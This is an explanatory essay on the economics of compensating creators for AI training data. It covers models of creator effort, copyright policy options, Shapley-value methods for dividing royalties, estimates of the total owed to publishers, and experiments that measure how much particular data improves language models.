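Ownership helps only partly. Suppose c is 1 and a creator is fully original, with β = 0, so each unit of effort adds 1 to K. A creator who gets a price p per unit supplies p units. Society does best with one unit of effort, which is worth 1 and costs ½, for a gain of ½. The firm has to pay h per unit to get h units, so it earns h − h², which is highest at h = ½. The firm then makes ¼ and the creator ⅛, so ⅛ of value is lost. This happens even with clear property rights and no negotiating costs, because the firm buys less to keep down the price it pays.

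Creators who follow the crowd fall less far short of the level of effort that would be best for society. Their work overlaps, so extra effort is worth little even to society, and the firm gains little by reducing it further. In a large market of identical creators who all follow the trend, effort settles at about 79 per cent of the best level, compared with 50 per cent for original creators. Dai and colleagues call the difference an originality penalty. The term refers to original creators' larger shortfall in effort, not to a lower price per unit.

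A January draft of *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) attributed the shortfall in creators' effort partly to overlap between their works, much as Acemoglu and colleagues explain low prices for personal data. The July version attributes it to the buyer's market power alone, with overlap only determining who suffers most. Under the July explanation, a rule that dealt only with overlap would leave the main problem in place.

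### The drift towards uniform content

Dai and colleagues then let the model run over time. Training data goes out of date, and creators who follow trends rely more on AI as it improves, which makes their work more alike. The firm pays everyone the same price. As similar material piles up, its value falls and pulls the price down for original creators too. Once the extra value of similar work has shrunk to nothing, the price cannot exceed

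p* = 1 / (1 + N_C/N_O)

where N_C and N_O are the numbers of conforming and original creators at that price. With nine conformists for every original creator, the ceiling is 0.1, although a unit of original work can be worth up to 1. Original creators with better options leave.

Without them, no amount of conforming work can raise precision above a fixed limit, because the shared bias never averages out. If the variance of the shared trend and β are both 1, the limit is 1 when creators do not rely on AI and about 0.62 when the economic model's parameter for reliance on AI is also 1. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision, since a better AI model weakens its own supply of data.

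The model's prediction that original creators leave depends heavily on the single price. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that these creators would stay if the firm could recognise them and pay them more. They defend the single price by noting that firms buy web-scale data in bulk, where originality is hard to check. That is reasonable for scraped text, but developers already pay specialists individually. The model also assumes that the firm cares only about immediate profit, whereas a firm that planned ahead would have a reason to keep original creators in business.

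### An intermediary with a two-part price

Their remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators together. It pays each creator the unit price that leads to the best level of effort, then uses lump sums to divide the gains. In the earlier example, a unit price of 1 leads the creator to supply one unit of effort, but the firm would pay 1 for something worth 1 and gain nothing from taking part. So the intermediary takes 0.25 from the creator and passes it to the firm as a discount. The firm pays 0.75 and keeps 0.25, as much as before. The creator receives 0.75, spends 0.5 on effort and also keeps 0.25, twice as much as before. These figures assume equal bargaining power, no running costs and nothing to fall back on if the talks fail.

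When there are many creators, the intermediary divides the group's gains according to how much each creator adds to the total as everyone's effort rises from zero. Original creators therefore get larger shares. The January draft proposed a cruder version, a levy on popular content to fund a bonus for originality. It also pointed out that if creators ran the intermediary by majority vote, conformist creators could abolish the bonus.

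Dai and colleagues do not present this as a finished policy. The intermediary has to know everyone's effort, originality and alternatives, and act faithfully for its members. It would probably need an exemption from competition law, and perhaps compulsory membership. Setting a price would also become harder over time. A regulator can start from what readers used to pay for journalism, but will lose that guide if AI companies become the main buyers.

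### Models that reach other conclusions

Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that developers use too many works to license them individually. Whether full copyright or none is better then depends on how much AI harms the original providers and how much their content improves training. But a rule that judges each use afterwards, as fair use does, can do better on average than either. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, describe the 2024 version of Gans's model as a liability system in which developers may train first and owners who suffer harm can then claim compensation. For small AI models with an identifiable set of sources, Gans favoured ordinary copyright. Compared with Peukert's licence, the liability system would direct money to owners who can prove harm, and would do less for a writer who never writes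 their next book.

Liang and Lu propose that an AI output should count as infringing a work if the model could not have produced it without that work in its training data. They prove that if extremely unusual works are rare enough, nearly everything a model can generate will eventually be non-infringing as the training data grows, because the model could have produced the same output from other works. If creative fields keep producing such works, some outputs will always depend on a single work. Payment under this rule would go mainly to the creators of extremely unusual works and leave most contributors with nothing.

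Liang and Lu also model the market over time. In their model, generous fair use raises welfare while training data is plentiful but lowers it once new human work becomes scarce. This result fits Peukert's distinction between stock and flow, but suggests that the best rule could change as developers use up existing material.

Luo and colleagues reach a different conclusion about how payment affects creators' sales. In their model, a platform that doesn't pay for data has to set prices that keep creators from leaving. If the law requires the platform to share AI revenue, that share is enough to keep the weaker of its two creators, so the platform raises the price of human work and she loses all her sales to AI. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases. Both creators earn more, and total surplus rises because more buyers get something that matches their taste, but users and the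 platform are worse off.

Luo and colleagues' result depends on one company selling both human and AI work, as Shutterstock does, so it applies less directly to a chatbot company that licenses newspapers. The creators in their model also supply existing work at a fixed cost. If a displaced illustrator stopped drawing, the payments would not bring in new data, which is the purpose of Peukert's royalties.

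### Free training with separate support

Another option is to let developers train without charge and pay creators by other means, such as grants, prizes or direct subsidies. Users would pay no royalty on existing works, and small developers could compete without first getting licences. ICLE's *A Competition Policy Analysis of Copyright Protection in Generative AI* calls copyright a potentially major barrier to entry, though it also sees a possible existential threat to creative industries. According to an article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, both AI and content markets will become more concentrated without non-discriminatory access. These concerns about entry and concentration are stronger objections to private deals than to a statutory licence, which offers every developer the same terms.

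Peukert cites evidence that research output, patents and new ventures have grown about 0.5 per cent faster in countries whose copyright law allows data mining. This is a correlation between countries that differ in many other ways, and it does not show whether creators needed support.

Public funding would avoid the higher AI prices that come with a royalty. In the earlier example, each dollar that reaches creators costs users and developers a total of $1.54 when κ is 0.5 and $1.11 when it is 0.9. General taxes would be a cheaper way to fund creators if their total cost to the economy were lower than that for each dollar creators receive. With Peukert's own settings, though, developers compete so strongly that replacing the royalty with taxes would save only about $0.3 billion a year. Nearly all of that saving is the licence's overhead, and grants have overheads too.

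Peukert rejects subsidies and prizes mainly because they need a lasting public budget and detailed information, while royalties grow automatically with the market. But he accepts that exceptions or subsidies may work better where administration is expensive and creators respond weakly to money. Royalties also require information, since someone has to set the rate and divide the pool. A fund that pays by volume would reward the uniform content that worries Dai and colleagues, and one that tries to reward originality would need judges, as prizes do.

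## Calculating each contributor's share with the Shapley value

A collecting society has to divide royalties among thousands of owners whose works are not equally useful. Computer scientists who study this problem mostly use the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the parties could have joined. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a measure of what a player can expect to gain from taking part in a game, and people later began using it as a rule for dividing money fairly.

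### The formula

Suppose there are n parties, and let v(S) be the value that a group S can create without anyone else. Party i's Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The last bracket is what i adds by joining S. The fraction before it is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

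Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to the total value. Symmetry requires equal payments to two parties who add the same amount to every group. The null player axiom requires that a party who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Linearity requires that if a product earns money in two markets, each party's payments for the separate markets add up to its payment calculated for both together.

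In the earlier example of two archives that can replace each other, a lab earns $40 million with neither archive, $70 million with either one and $80 million with both. The archives earn nothing without the lab. The three parties can join in six orders, and each row below shows what each party adds when it joins.

| Order of joining | Lab | Archive A | Archive B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, A, B | 40 | 30 | 10 |
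| Lab, B, A | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| A, lab, B | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| B, lab, A | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| A, B, lab | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, lab | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 63.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |

A simpler measure, leave-one-out, counts only what each archive adds when the lab already has the other, which is 10. The next table compares these two measures with the earlier bargaining results and adds a case in which the archives are exact copies, so the lab earns 70 with both archives.

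| Payment to each archive | Lab earns 80 with both | Lab earns 70 with both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 0 |
| Owners bargain separately | 5 | 0 |
| Owners bargain jointly | 10 | 7.50 |
| Shapley value | 8.33 | 5 |

Separate bargaining, like leave-one-out, leaves out what an archive would be worth without the other, while joint bargaining counts what the two archives add together. The Shapley value falls between these because it counts an archive's contribution both as the lab's only archive and as its second.

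Leave-one-out also fails when the archives add value only in combination. If the lab earns 40 with one archive or none and 80 with both, each archive's leave-one-out score is 40. Paying both owners their scores would cost 80 and leave the lab with nothing, although it could earn 40 without them. The Shapley value gives each owner 13.33 and the lab 53.33.

### Valuing training data

*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies the Shapley value to machine learning. It treats each training example as a contributor, and the value of a group of examples is the test score of a model trained only on that group. Examples with low values were often outliers or corrupted, and examples with high values showed what kind of data would be worth collecting next.

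An exact calculation requires a trained model for every possible group of datasets. Two datasets form four groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024. The 73 publicly announced data deals that Jia and colleagues collected would form about nine billion trillion. Nobody can train that many models, so researchers estimate the values.

Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values by sampling random orders of the data. In each order, they added the data piece by piece and stopped once more data barely changed the score. In the two-archive example, 100 random orders would give a typical error of about 1.1 on the true value of 8.33, and cutting that error to 0.11 would take 10,000 orders. Even 100 orders would be infeasible for a frontier model, because each one requires many training runs.

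Random variation is a further problem, because two models trained on the same data end up with slightly different scores, and the difference can easily exceed what a small contributor adds. *Data Banzhaf* (Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia, 2023) gives every group equal weight, which produces more stable rankings, but the resulting values don't satisfy the efficiency axiom. In the two-archive example, they are 65 for the lab and 10 for each archive, a total of 85 when there is only 80 to share. Scaling them down to total 80 would give each archive 9.41.

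*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which Wang and Jia wrote with Prateek Mittal and Dawn Song, presents a method that needs no retraining. At each training step, every example in the current batch contributes a small change to the model's weights. The method compares that change with the one that would most improve the model's predictions on some test text. The example's score is positive if the two changes point the same way, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. An example's value is the sum of its scores over the whole run. The fastest version of the method adds very little to training time.

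This makes the calculation feasible at large scale, but it measures something different, because the score depends on what the model had already learned when it reached an example. If two newspapers carry the same agency story, the one whose copy comes up first in training will probably earn more. The Shapley value averages over orders to remove this kind of luck. Only the developer can do the calculation, so contributors would have to trust the company that owes them money. The next section covers experiments on how well such estimates agree with actual retraining.

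The calculation is much smaller for content used when a model answers a question. If a system fetches four pages, there are only 16 groups of pages, and the system can write an answer from each without retraining, though somebody still has to score the answers. Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* describes a commercial scheme with a similar aim, in which an AI platform would pay based on how much a page contributed to an answer and how much the answer was worth. A Microsoft vice-president told Digiday that pricing every use individually becomes complex and unpredictable, and that buyers need to know roughly what they will pay.

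### The Shapley Royalty Share

Generative models make it possible to value data by output instead of by test score. In Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, the starting point is that such a model assigns a probability to everything it could produce. Suppose a user pays for an image x. The value of a group S of copyright owners is then

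v(S) = log [p_S(x) / p_∅(x)]

Here p_S(x) is the probability of that same image under a model trained on the group's works and a common base, and p_∅(x) is its probability under a model trained on the base alone, which could be works in the public domain. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and each extra bit means the image is twice as likely.

Suppose owner A's works make the image eight times as likely as under the base model, owner B's make it twice as likely, and both together make it eight times as likely. Taking base-2 logarithms gives values of 3 bits for A, 1 bit for B and 3 bits for both. Owner A adds 3 bits by joining first and 2 by joining second, an average of 2.5. Owner B adds 1 or 0, an average of 0.5. These averages are their Shapley values. The Shapley Royalty Share is each owner's Shapley value divided by the total, so A gets 83 per cent and B gets 17 per cent.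 If the developer passes on 30 cents of the price, A receives 25 cents and B receives 5. Leave-one-out would pay B nothing, because removing B's works leaves the value at 3 bits. Owners with negative Shapley values get zero.

The 30 cents is an invented figure, because the formula does not determine how much the developer should pass on. Wang and colleagues accept that developers should keep part of the revenue to cover the cost of training. Their calculation only divides a royalty pool among owners, whereas the two-archive calculation included the lab as one of the parties.

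They tested the method with a few owners at a time. They trained a model on the WikiArt collection without paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on different combinations of the four artists' work. The artist whose style an image resembled received the largest share, and when a prompt asked for a mixture of styles, the method divided the royalty among those artists. The method also worked in a similar test with the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google.

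For text, the owners were five collections: PubMed abstracts, PubMed full-text papers, Wikipedia, the code site GitHub and European Parliament proceedings. When the output was a medical abstract, the two PubMed collections earned the most and Wikipedia earned a little. The parliamentary proceedings had a negative value, probably because much of that text is not in English.

These tests show that the method can rank sources sensibly when the right ranking is obvious. They are weaker evidence that it gets the amounts right, since nobody knows the correct amounts. Each owner's works were also a large part of the material in a late stage of training, which makes their influence much easier to detect than that of one publisher among trillions of words. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of owners, and warn that shares for very small sources would be minimal and noisy.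 It would suit a record label or a stock image library, which could then pay its own artists by some other rule.

When prompts asked for images unrelated to any of the four owners, the formula still gave each owner about a quarter of the pool. If none of them contributed to the image, each should receive nothing, though Wang and colleagues count the result as a success because no owner gets a disproportionate payment. The problem arises because the formula divides each owner's value by the total, which measures how much the owners' works mattered, and the resulting shares no longer reflect that amount. A developer could correct this by making the pool smaller whenever the total is close to zero.

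Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of what users pay for. Without Monet's paintings, a model might be very unlikely to produce a particular picture of a garden, but it could produce another one that the user likes just as much. The formula would credit Monet's estate with a large contribution even though the user would have lost nothing. The log-likelihood measures how distinctively an owner's data shaped the output, which could differ considerably from the owner's effect on revenue in a market for generic illustrations.

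### Splitting one owner into several

Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest, but note that some might pad their collections with AI-generated images or images they do not own. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, found a way to cheat without using false data. An owner can divide its collection among several companies and register each one separately, which they call a shell company attack.

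Suppose X and Y each own two of four equally useful datasets. A model is worth 24 with one dataset, 36 with two, 42 with three and 45 with all four, and the whole 45 goes to X and Y.

| How the owners register | X receives | Y receives in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each as one company | 22.50 | 22.50 |
| Y as two companies | 21.00 | 24.00 |
| Both as two companies | 22.50 | 22.50 |

When Y splits, its two halves can join at different times, so X is less often the first to join, when data is worth most. This moves 1.50 from X to Y. If X splits too, both owners return to their original shares, but an exact calculation then needs 16 models instead of 4.

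Diminishing returns alone do not make the attack profitable. In the example, each further dataset adds 24, 12, 6 and then 3, so the contributions fall by less and less. If they fell by a steady amount, such as 18, 13.5, 9 and 4.5, splitting would change nothing. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting pays on average if

U(s+3) − 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) − U(s) > 0

where U(s) is the expected value of a model that trained on s examples. Economists call this property prudence. It is common in machine learning, where performance typically levels off as more data of the same type comes in, and the curve that Jones and Tonetti fitted has it too.

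They propose calculating a Shapley value for every data point and paying each group the sum of its members' values. In the example, each dataset is then worth 11.25 and Y receives 22.50 no matter how it registers. Lee and colleagues add a fifth axiom, faithfulness, which requires that a group's payment not depend on how other people divide their data. They prove that, once the original four axioms are restated for groups, summing the individual values is the only rule that satisfies all five.

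However, the remedy brings back the enormous calculation that grouping was meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues reduce it by showing that most terms in the sum are negligible. If a group holds a fixed fraction of n data points, their method needs a number of model evaluations that grows only slightly faster than n, whereas adding up separate estimates for its members would take a number that grows roughly with n². Each evaluation still means training a model on some subset of the data, so a collection of a million articles would need millions of training runs. Frontier developers would therefore have to combine the method with a shortcut that avoids retraining.

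The Shapley value gives very small groups of data owners as much weight as very large ones, but a language model trained on a dozen articles produces nonsense. Much of an owner's payment would then depend on the scores of models that nobody would sell. Lee and colleagues suggest setting a minimum group size, reasoning that below it a method that needs a lot of data will hardly do better than one with no data.

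Paying by the data point still rewards copying. Suppose an article is worth 12 and only its publisher owns it. If a rival site registers a copy, each site gets 6. If the rival registers three copies, it gets 9 and the publisher gets 3. The faithfulness axiom doesn't prevent this because it rules out gains from regrouping the same data, whereas copying adds new entries to the calculation. A fund would have to remove duplicates before calculating shares and then decide who owned the original, which could be hard when hundreds of sites carry the same agency story.

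Splitting can also backfire if the developer is one of the parties. Suppose the calculation includes the lab from the four-dataset example, and the lab earns nothing without data. With two owners, X and Y receive 9 each and the lab keeps 27. If Y splits into two companies, Y's total falls to 8.50 and the lab's share rises to 28.25. Splitting takes money from other owners when the pool is fixed, but here it also shifts money from the owners as a group to the lab, much as separate bargaining does when owners hold substitutes. Splitting is therefore mainly a danger to a collecting society that has already received its fee.

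### Estimates of the total owed

None of these methods can produce a sum of money until somebody works out how much there is to divide. The most detailed attempt covers search and social media, not AI. In *Paying for News*, Holder, Mateen and colleagues (2023) estimated that Google and Facebook would owe American news publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year under the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill that would let publishers bargain collectively.

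Holder and colleagues first estimated how much advertising revenue comes from news. Facebook earned roughly $29 billion from American users in 2022, and survey answers implied that people spent 13.2 per cent of their Facebook time on news, which makes about $3.8 billion. Google earned about $57 billion from search advertising in the United States. A Swiss study by the consultancy FehrAdvice suggested that at least half of searches are for information and that news publishers' content meets 70 per cent of the demand in those searches, which gives about $21 billion. Holder and colleagues then assigned publishers half, or $1.9 billion from Facebook and $10–12 billion from Google.

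The case for an equal split rests on Nash's bargaining theory and past licensing deals. An equal split is also the Shapley value for two parties who can earn nothing from news without each other. It treats thousands of publishers as a single seller, which is reasonable for a law that allows collective bargaining but would overstate what they could expect if each negotiated alone.

The assumption that platforms cannot do without news is more doubtful. Holder and colleagues call news a "must-have" and argue that Facebook would rather pay for it than remove it. Facebook had blocked news in Canada a few months before they published. If Canadians kept scrolling through other posts and saw as many advertisements as before, news had added much less revenue than Facebook earned from the time people spent on it.

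The paper's conclusion holds even if publishers receive 30 per cent instead of half, which would still give them over $7 billion. It is more sensitive to how news use is measured. Holder and colleagues cite a sample in which news made up 5.3 per cent of interactions on Canadian Facebook, and an Australian finding that Google displayed its "Top Stories" box for 8 to 14 per cent of searches. With those figures, half of the revenue comes to roughly $3–5 billion. This is probably too low, since news also appears elsewhere in search results. For comparison, Australian publishers were receiving about US$150 million a year from the two companies, or around $2 billion when scaled to America's population. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, partly funded the work of two of the paper's four authors.

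In November 2026, Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that the consultancy Mather Economics had estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. Mather based this on the current revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and an economic model that draws on scaling laws, the formulas developers use to predict how performance improves with more data and computing. Mather thought this market could be larger than American display advertising within three years.

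Mather has an interest in the answer. According to Digiday, the RSL Collective had hired Mather's founder to develop its prices. RSL is a non-profit that sells licences on behalf of publishers and is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective. It had already been telling publishers that AI licensing was a $100 billion opportunity, according to WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026). At Mather's percentages, reaching $100 billion would require AI revenue of between $290 billion and $670 billion a year.

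A defensible way to turn a scaling law into a revenue share is to price all data at what the last unit adds. Suppose revenue R is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data. One more unit of data then adds ηR/D in revenue. A developer that pays this price for all D units pays ηR in total, so the data owners' share of revenue is η. With the η of 0.06 from the earlier example, that is 6 per cent. If Mather reasoned in this way, its range corresponds to an η between 0.15 and 0.35. The range would then measure what data adds at the margin, and data owners who bargained together could demand more.

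Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, but revenue depends on what customers will pay for the result. A small improvement in prediction may determine whether a model can finish a day's work, or may make no difference to anyone. The exponent also covers all training data, including public-domain books, government documents, text generated by other models and material that developers have already bought from contractors, so news and magazine publishers could claim only their part of the data's share.

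An article that The Living Library excerpted proposes finding that part from the mixture, the proportion of each type of data that developers choose when they train a model. A type that they use heavily is presumably more valuable to them. This evidence has the advantage of coming from the buyer's own choices. But a developer may favour a source because it is free, safe to use or plentiful, and developers do not normally publish their mixtures in the detail the calculation would need.

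In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wages, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. For a current model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's summary gives more than 10 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 7.5 trillion words. At a fast pace of 1,000 words an hour and a low wage of $5 an hour, writing them would cost about $37 billion.

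Replacement cost shows how much human work the models depend on, but it is a poor guide to the price of the text. If the existing 7.5 trillion words were unavailable, a developer would buy a much smaller amount of better text or build a weaker model, rather than commission that many words again. For a single owner, replacement cost sets a ceiling on the price, which may be tiny even though the total for all writers is enormous. If a lab can pay a freelancer $500 to write an equivalent article, the owner of the original can't get more than $500 for it, however much the lab earns.

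### Who has a right to be paid

The Shapley value is considered fair because it satisfies four axioms. But the axioms apply only after someone has chosen the parties and decided what counts as value, so a critic who disagrees with those choices can accept all four and still reject the result.

Each party's share depends heavily on who is included in the calculation. Suppose the lab in the two-archive example can't train its model without one particular cloud company. If the calculation includes the cloud company as a fourth party, the lab and the cloud company get 35 each, and each archive's share falls from 8.33 to 5, even though neither archive has become less useful. Adding engineers, annotators and users would reduce the shares further. The royalty scheme of Wang and colleagues includes only copyright owners, which is a legal choice that can't be justified mathematically.

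The shares also depend on the chosen measure of value and starting point. A medical test favours medical archives, as the experiment with PubMed shows, so a developer that chose the test would influence who got paid. If the base model has already learned from public forum posts, those posts earn nothing, because the calculation begins after their contribution. The null player axiom also excludes an illustrator who loses commissions to a model that never trained on her work, because the Shapley value is based only on contribution. The liability system that Gans favours for large models would base payment on harm instead.

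Copyright law settles some of these questions, though not always in favour of the person who did the work. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a legal paper about Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, which lets developers mine works unless the owner objects. Licences agreed after an objection pay rightsholders, who may be publishers or record labels rather than the authors. The legal paper examines AI levies and residual rights as other ways of getting money to creators. Lee and colleagues' method could at least be used to calculate what each article contributed, since a newspaper's payment would be the sum of its articles' values. Whether the reporters receive any of that payment depends on their contracts.

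A defender of the Shapley value can fairly answer the moral objection by saying that the value was never meant to establish rights. Wang and colleagues present their scheme as a contract among the owners and developers who agree to take part, so consent settles who gets paid. But the parties may not want to stay in the contract. When the two archives are exact copies, the Shapley value gives the lab 60 and each archive 5. Together, the lab and one archive receive 65, but they could earn 70 without the other archive. Both would gain by dropping the other archive's owner, so a Shapley payment to that owner would last only if a law, or a promise the lab could not break, kept everyone in.

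## Experiments on how much particular data improves a model

A Shapley calculation requires knowing how good a model would be without a contributor's work. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that work, which computer scientists call an ablation. The result also measures the developer's outside option, because it shows how much quality the model would lose if the contributor refused to sell.

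### Models with and without publishers' work

In late 2023 Norwegian rights holders asked their government for compensation if developers trained language models on their material. The culture ministry told the National Library, which has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85 per cent of the country's newspapers, to measure how much that material improved a model. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each. A base model learned from 40 billion words that excluded the publishers' books and newspapers, while an extended model learned from 82 billion words that included them. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the base model went through its collection about three times and the extended model about twice. On 28 Norwegian-language tasks, the extended model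 scored 6.73 per cent higher on average.

The publishers' books and newspapers may not account for all of the improvement. They made up 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words, and most of the rest were probably foreign-language text that the team added to keep the mix of languages constant.

To compare types of publishing, the team gave the base model 10,000 further training steps on one type of material at a time.

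| Material added to the base model | Words, billions | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Nonfiction books improve the model by 3.22 per cent alone but by only 0.15 per cent on top of newspapers, so the two are largely interchangeable, like the archives in the bargaining example. If the newspapers signed first, book publishers could show almost no improvement from their own work. Under the Shapley value, newspapers would get credit for about 4.8 points of the joint gain and books for about 1.7. The base model did not get the extra training steps, so longer training may explain part of these gains. However, performance fell after fiction was added, so longer training did not guarantee an improvement.

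The result for fiction depends heavily on the choice of tests. The model trained on extra fiction wrote more varied text, but the tests did not cover creative writing or understanding a plot, the tasks where novels would be most likely to help.

Publishers' material made much less difference when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Mistral may have already learned from so much text that more of any kind added little, which would mean that publishers are replaceable. Or it may have already trained on similar Norwegian material, perhaps the same works, which would mean that a developer had already taken what publishers were trying to sell. The team could not tell which explanation was right because Mistral's training data is not public.

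Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, found that removing websites that bar AI crawlers had almost no effect for English. They took FineWeb-Edu, a large filtered collection of web pages, and removed every site whose robots.txt file barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8 per cent. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of the remaining text, averaged 42.8 per cent on ten standard tests, compared with 42.5 per cent for a model trained on the full collection. Removing another 1,158 news publishers, about 4 per cent of the text, resulted in an average of 42.6 per cent.

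Part of the reason is that a publisher can block crawlers on its own site but not on sites that copy its articles. Pages that shared a run of 50 tokens with *New York Times* articles made up 0.354 per cent of the full collection and 0.267 per cent of the filtered one. Fan and colleagues checked by hand and found that many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

Specialist material was harder to replace. After a model had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text, further training with blocked medical sites mixed in raised its score on questions from biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding blocked news sites in the same way did not help, even on questions drawn from Reuters articles.

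Fan and colleagues also conclude that models lose knowledge specific to the *Times* when its articles are missing, but the evidence for this is weak. On 1,000 factual questions written from those articles, the score fell from 28.9 to 27.5 per cent, a drop of 14 correct answers. Two equally good models answering independently would typically differ by about 20.

The Norwegian and English results are compatible. Publishers' work made up nearly a third of the Norwegian collection after the team added it, compared with roughly an eighth of the English one, and far less other text exists in a language with a few million speakers. The Norwegian publishers also contributed their work as a group, which is when bargaining theory predicts the highest price.

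### Models trained only on openly licensed text

A developer could also avoid dealing with publishers by using text that anyone may reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including government documents, research papers, computer code, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and books whose copyright has expired.

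The Common Pile paper first compares small models, each with 1.7 billion weights and trained on 28 billion tokens from a different text collection. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections in every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web text, did better in most tests, although the Common Pile model led on science and scholarly knowledge. The Common Pile model was weakest on everyday common sense. One common-sense test rewards familiarity with blogs, hobbies, sport and how-to guides, and little such writing carries an open licence. The clearest gap in freely usable text is therefore in work by people who have almost no individual bargaining power.

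Kandpal and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion weights, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat models of the same size trained on as many tokens, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. The second was competitive with Llama 2. So a developer could have matched a small model from 2023 without using any publisher's unlicensed text.

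Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. Comma's 2-trillion-token run already repeated some sources up to 16 times. A frontier model trained on the same mixture would repeat them up to about 80 times at the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, and heavy repetition brings diminishing returns.

Open collections can still lower prices for everyone else because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe, they are substitutes for data sold privately. Wikipedia editors and StackExchange contributors have thus helped to limit what commercial publishers can charge, without being paid themselves. Many of them chose their licences before anyone trained a chatbot. Some of those licences require credit to the author, but Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a model's answers back to the responsible texts remains an open research problem.

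### What a model remembers of one book

Outside researchers cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can compare its answers about books that were and were not in a known collection. Jia and Nagaraj's *Cloze Encounters* (2025) does this with Books3, a set of about 196,000 pirated books that a programmer put online for training language models. They chose 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. They took up to 100 short passages from each book, hid a name in each passage and asked the model to supply it.

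Simply comparing books in Books3 with books outside it would be misleading, because the books that pirates chose to copy may also be the ones people discuss online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year. Books3 contains unusually many books from the 2010s, so a book from 2018 was much more likely to be in it than one from 2022. If publication year affects a model's answers only by changing a book's chance of inclusion, this difference between years isolates the effect of inclusion. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, since newer books have had less time to attract reviews and summaries.

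Inclusion raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 2.3. These models averaged only 12 and 11 per cent on the task, so the relative gains were 23 and 21 per cent. Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model gained 7 to 9 per cent. The effect was larger for books with few reader reviews and negative for the most popular ones, a result Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling.

*Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a critique of the study, objects that filling in names measures memorisation, and that a model could improve at it without becoming a better translator or summariser. The objection is sound against the claim that Books3 improved "performance" in general. The study still provides good evidence about substitution, since training on an obscure book has an effect that reviews and summaries elsewhere don't reproduce. An obscure book's author therefore has a unique product,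 though perhaps few customers ask about it, while a bestseller has many such customers but also many substitutes.

The study also suggests that larger models retain more from each rare source. The version of Llama with 70 billion weights showed an effect and the version with 8 billion did not, although the two probably trained on similar text. If larger models do retain more, Fan and colleagues' results from a model with 1.5 billion weights may understate what a frontier model learns from one publisher, a possibility they leave open.

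### Testing attribution scores

Retraining a model without each contributor's data in turn would take far too much computation, so researchers use data attribution methods to predict the result. Many of these methods, including the single-run method in the previous section, score a document by the direction in which it pushes the model's weights. The standard check is to remove a random set of documents, retrain the model, and compare the change in its performance with the change predicted by adding up the documents' scores. Researchers repeat this for many sets and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

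Fan and colleagues considered such methods but chose retraining. They argue that scores based on these directions can be inaccurate, partly because they predict the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Loss is an imperfect guide to how well a model does its tasks. Jia and Nagaraj point out that attribution research has mostly used smaller models. Checking a method on a frontier model with 100 random sets would take 100 frontier training runs. Claims about accuracy at that scale therefore rely on extrapolation or on checks that need less computation, such as resuming training from a saved copy of the model, as Fan and colleagues did with the medical sites.

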